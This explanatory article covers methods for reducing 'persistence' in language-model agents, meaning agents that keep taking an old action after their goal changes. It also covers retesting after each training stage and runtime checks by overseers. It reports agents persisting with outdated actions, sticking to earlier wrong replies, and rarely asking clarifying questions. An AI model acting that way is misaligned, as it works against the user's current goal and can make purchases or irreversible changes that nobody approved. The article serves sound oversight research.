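The replacement task has to be similar to the original. Liu and colleagues picked it from the ten training tasks with the closest wording. When they picked tasks at random instead, the results were close to those of ordinary training. Liu and colleagues suggest that an unrelated task already makes the recorded response unlikely, which leaves little for the penalty to correct. For example, if the recorded action puts a mug in a drawer, a task about putting the mug in a safe tests whether the model noticed the destination, which a task about washing a tomato would not do.

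The researchers tested the trained models on out-of-distribution tasks, meaning types of task or categories of product left out of training. Qwen3-8B's average success rate rose from 42.5% with ordinary training to 47.6% with TPNLL. Qwen3-14B's rose from 47.1% to 52.6%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 36.8% to 40.1%. Each average covers only three training runs, and results varied between runs. Qwen3-8B's gain was clearest in the science simulation, where it was about seven points and the runs agreed closely.

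An agent that succeeds more often on new tasks may still keep taking an old action when its goal changes, so the researchers also repeated the task-replacement test. On replacement tasks not used in training, Qwen3-8B persisted with old actions less after TPNLL than after ordinary training.

They also adapted the method to reinforcement learning with Qwen3-4B. The adapted version takes some responses that scored below average on the original task and makes them less likely under a similar task too. Persistence ended at 28.4% in the shop, 8.6% in the household and 1.1% in the science simulation. The method removed about a quarter of the rise that ordinary reinforcement learning had caused in the shop, about a third in the household and about two thirds in the science simulation. TPNLL is worth using, but an overseer can't assume it has removed the problem.

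Raising the penalty's weight from 0.3 to 0.7 improved Qwen3-8B's success in the household but lowered it in the shop, to slightly below the level reached with ordinary training.

### Rewarding the agent for switching

Developers can also reward an agent for taking a suitable new action, but this works only if the agent sometimes takes that action during training. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how often the action must occur. They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million text games, then trained them further with reinforcement learning.

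In one game, a locked chest blocks the exit, and the agent has a key and a hammer. The key normally opens the chest 80% of the time. But in 5% of games the rule has changed, so the key never works and the hammer does. A failed key looks the same in both cases. After k failures, the probability that the rule has changed is

P(changed) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^k)

because a working key fails k times in a row with probability 0.2^k. The probability starts at 5% and rises to 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three.

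If the agent has one attempt left, the hammer will succeed with probability P and the key with probability 0.8 × (1 − P). The hammer is the better choice once P exceeds about 44%, so the agent should try the key twice and then switch.

The models had learned from a scripted player that switched with probability P. Before reinforcement learning, they imitated it closely, giving the hammer a probability of 22% after one failure and 56% after two. After reinforcement learning, those probabilities were 10% and 77%. The training had made the models more likely to switch when switching was the better choice and less likely when it wasn't, even though most of the rewards came from using the key.

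This changed when the researchers made the right switch rare by altering the scripted player so that it usually switched too late. When the switch made up no more than 1 in 232 of the decisions that followed two failures in the training games, none of 90 runs learned it. Reinforcement learning made the switch even rarer, because it kept rewarding the key.

The reason lies in how the training algorithm learns. The model plays each problem several times, and the algorithm compares the rewards within that group of attempts. If the rule has changed and no attempt uses the hammer in time, every attempt earns 0 and the group teaches nothing. So what matters is the number of groups in which at least one attempt switches and wins. Before training, researchers can estimate the expected number by adding up

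1 − (1 − q)^N

over all the groups, where N is the number of attempts in a group and q is the probability that one attempt switches and wins.

Suppose q is 2% (an invented value) in games where the rule has changed, and the rule has changed in 5% of the problems. A run of 102,400 attempts in groups of 4 has 1,280 groups with a changed rule. Each has a 7.8% chance of at least one success, so about 99 groups succeed. With groups of 256, the same number of attempts includes only 20 groups with a changed rule, and nearly all of them succeed.

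Across 400 runs, the chance of learning to switch was 10% with about 10 expected successful groups, 50% with about 35, and 90% with about 80. Most runs learned to switch for either all nine rules tested or none, so one failed run is weak evidence that a method doesn't work.

The count also suggests that when a run fails, it is better to keep training than to start over. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that none of the 90 shorter runs had learned. Showing the same 400 problems eight times each, instead of once, raised successful runs from 1 in 10 to all 10. Dividing a fixed amount of training among several fresh starts made success less likely, because each restart lost the model's progress.

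The figure of 35 is specific to this game and training method. With a lower learning rate, for example, a run needed two to three times as many successful groups. The largest model had 85 million parameters, about a hundredth the size of Qwen3-8B. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues wanted to repeat the experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model, but that model could not yet play whole games reliably. Their agents also had to infer from repeated failures that the goal had changed, whereas people can tell a language-model agent directly.

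Before starting reinforcement learning, developers should include cases in which the goal changes and measure how often the agent already responds correctly. If it almost never does, they should first add demonstrations of the correct response, since models that had seen more examples of timely switching were more likely to learn from the reward.

### Using single-turn answers as an anchor

Those methods mainly address tendencies that come from training. An agent may also stick to what it said earlier in a conversation, a tendency that *Breaking Contextual Inertia* calls contextual inertia. The paper examined conversations in which a model's final answer was wrong, even though the model usually answered correctly when given all the information at once. A second language model attributed 70% to 90% of these errors to the first model's earlier replies.

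The proposed remedy uses the model's better single-turn answers as an anchor. Researchers merge the user's information, with any corrections, into one prompt. They keep only those conversations in which the model does better with the merged prompt than with the full history. During reinforcement learning, the model answers from the full history and earns

R = R_correct + R_anchor / G

where R_correct is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and G is the number of answers the model gives to each conversation. R_anchor is the average probability per token (a geometric mean) that the original model gives to the answer when it sees only the merged prompt.

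If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, their product is 0.216 and R_anchor is its cube root, 0.6. With eight answers per conversation, the reward is 1 + 0.6/8 = 1.075 if the answer is correct and 0.075 if it is incorrect. The anchor therefore favours answers that the model would have given without the misleading history, but a correct answer always gets a higher reward than an incorrect one.

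The researchers trained four small models on mathematics problems. In some conversations, the user added information bit by bit. In others, the user began with wrong information and then corrected it, which is closer to a change of goal. The table gives the average accuracy of the four models.

| Training | Information added gradually | Information corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 67% |
| Reinforcement learning without the anchor | 72% | 77% |
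| Reinforcement learning with the anchor | 78% | 78% |

The anchor clearly helped when information arrived gradually, but added almost nothing when the user corrected an earlier statement. Most of the improvement on corrections came from practising such conversations and earning a reward for the right answer. The anchor may be more useful when answers can't be checked automatically, because training on the anchor reward (R_anchor) alone worked about as well as training on both rewards.

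After training, the models still stayed close to earlier replies that had been leading to a right answer, but less close to those that had been leading to a wrong one. Training only on mathematics also improved their programming. The method can't help with problems that a model fails even when one prompt contains all the information. The paper doesn't test the method on agents that have already changed something in the world. The merged prompt for such an agent would have to describe the current state of its work as well as the current goal.

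### Testing again after each stage of training

None of these methods removes persistence reliably enough for an overseer to stop testing. Because persistence can rise during training, a test result from before a training stage is weak evidence about how the agent will behave afterwards. An overseer should therefore keep a set of task-replacement cases and test the agent on them after every stage, including small updates meant to improve something else.

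Developers must keep these test cases out of the training data, or the agent may learn the answers. The cases should include minor changes of goal as well as major ones, since a strong default mostly interferes with minor ones. If agents' habits resemble those of rats, the overseer should also run the cases with the same tools, prompts and layout that the agent will have when deployed.

A clean result is easy to overrate. Suppose an agent shows no persistence in 300 independent cases. If its true rate of persistence is p, the probability of this result is

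(1 − p)^300

If an agent repeats its old action after 1% of goal changes, the chance that it never does so in 300 independent trials is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. A test with no failures in 300 trials therefore can't rule out rates below about 1% at 95% confidence. At a 1% rate, the agent would repeat its old action about 100 times if its goal changed in 10,000 situations like those tested.

As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the failure rate after a test with no failures is 3 divided by the number of cases. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, the overseer would need about 3,000 cases with no failures. One failure in 300 cases raises the upper limit to about 1.6%.

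The cases have to be independent. If the 300 responses come from sampling 60 situations five times each, they may count as only 60 cases, which would raise the upper limit to about 5%. The limit also applies only to situations like those in the test. If the overseer chose easy cases, or left out the agent's most practised routines, the true rate in use could be much higher.

### Running the agent

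Any test that is practical to run can miss a low rate of persistence, so the software that runs the agent also needs to check the agent against the current goal. It should do this before each subroutine starts, at points inside the subroutine where the agent can safely be interrupted, and immediately before any action that the agent can't undo.

When the task changes, the software should treat earlier approvals, such as permission to make a purchase, as expired and ask the user again. It should also give the agent a fresh prompt that contains the new goal and the facts it needs, without the record of how it pursued the old goal.

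An overseer shouldn't rely on the agent to ask these questions. In Liu and colleagues' experiment with garbled tasks, the five models asked no questions in 82% of 2,250 episodes.

The overseer should also keep a written record of the habits that are meant to persist, listing what triggers each one, what the agent does, why the habit is kept and who may change it. For example, the record for an office agent might include a habit of asking for confirmation before deleting files, whatever its task, which only the agent's designers can remove.

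Every retest should cover both the actions that ought to change with the goal and the habits that ought not to. Training that makes an agent more sensitive to its task could weaken a useful habit. For example, asking for confirmation may be right under both the original task and its replacement, yet TPNLL penalises the model if the gap between its two predictions narrows. Developers could leave such responses out of the penalty and check afterwards that the agent still asks before it deletes anything.
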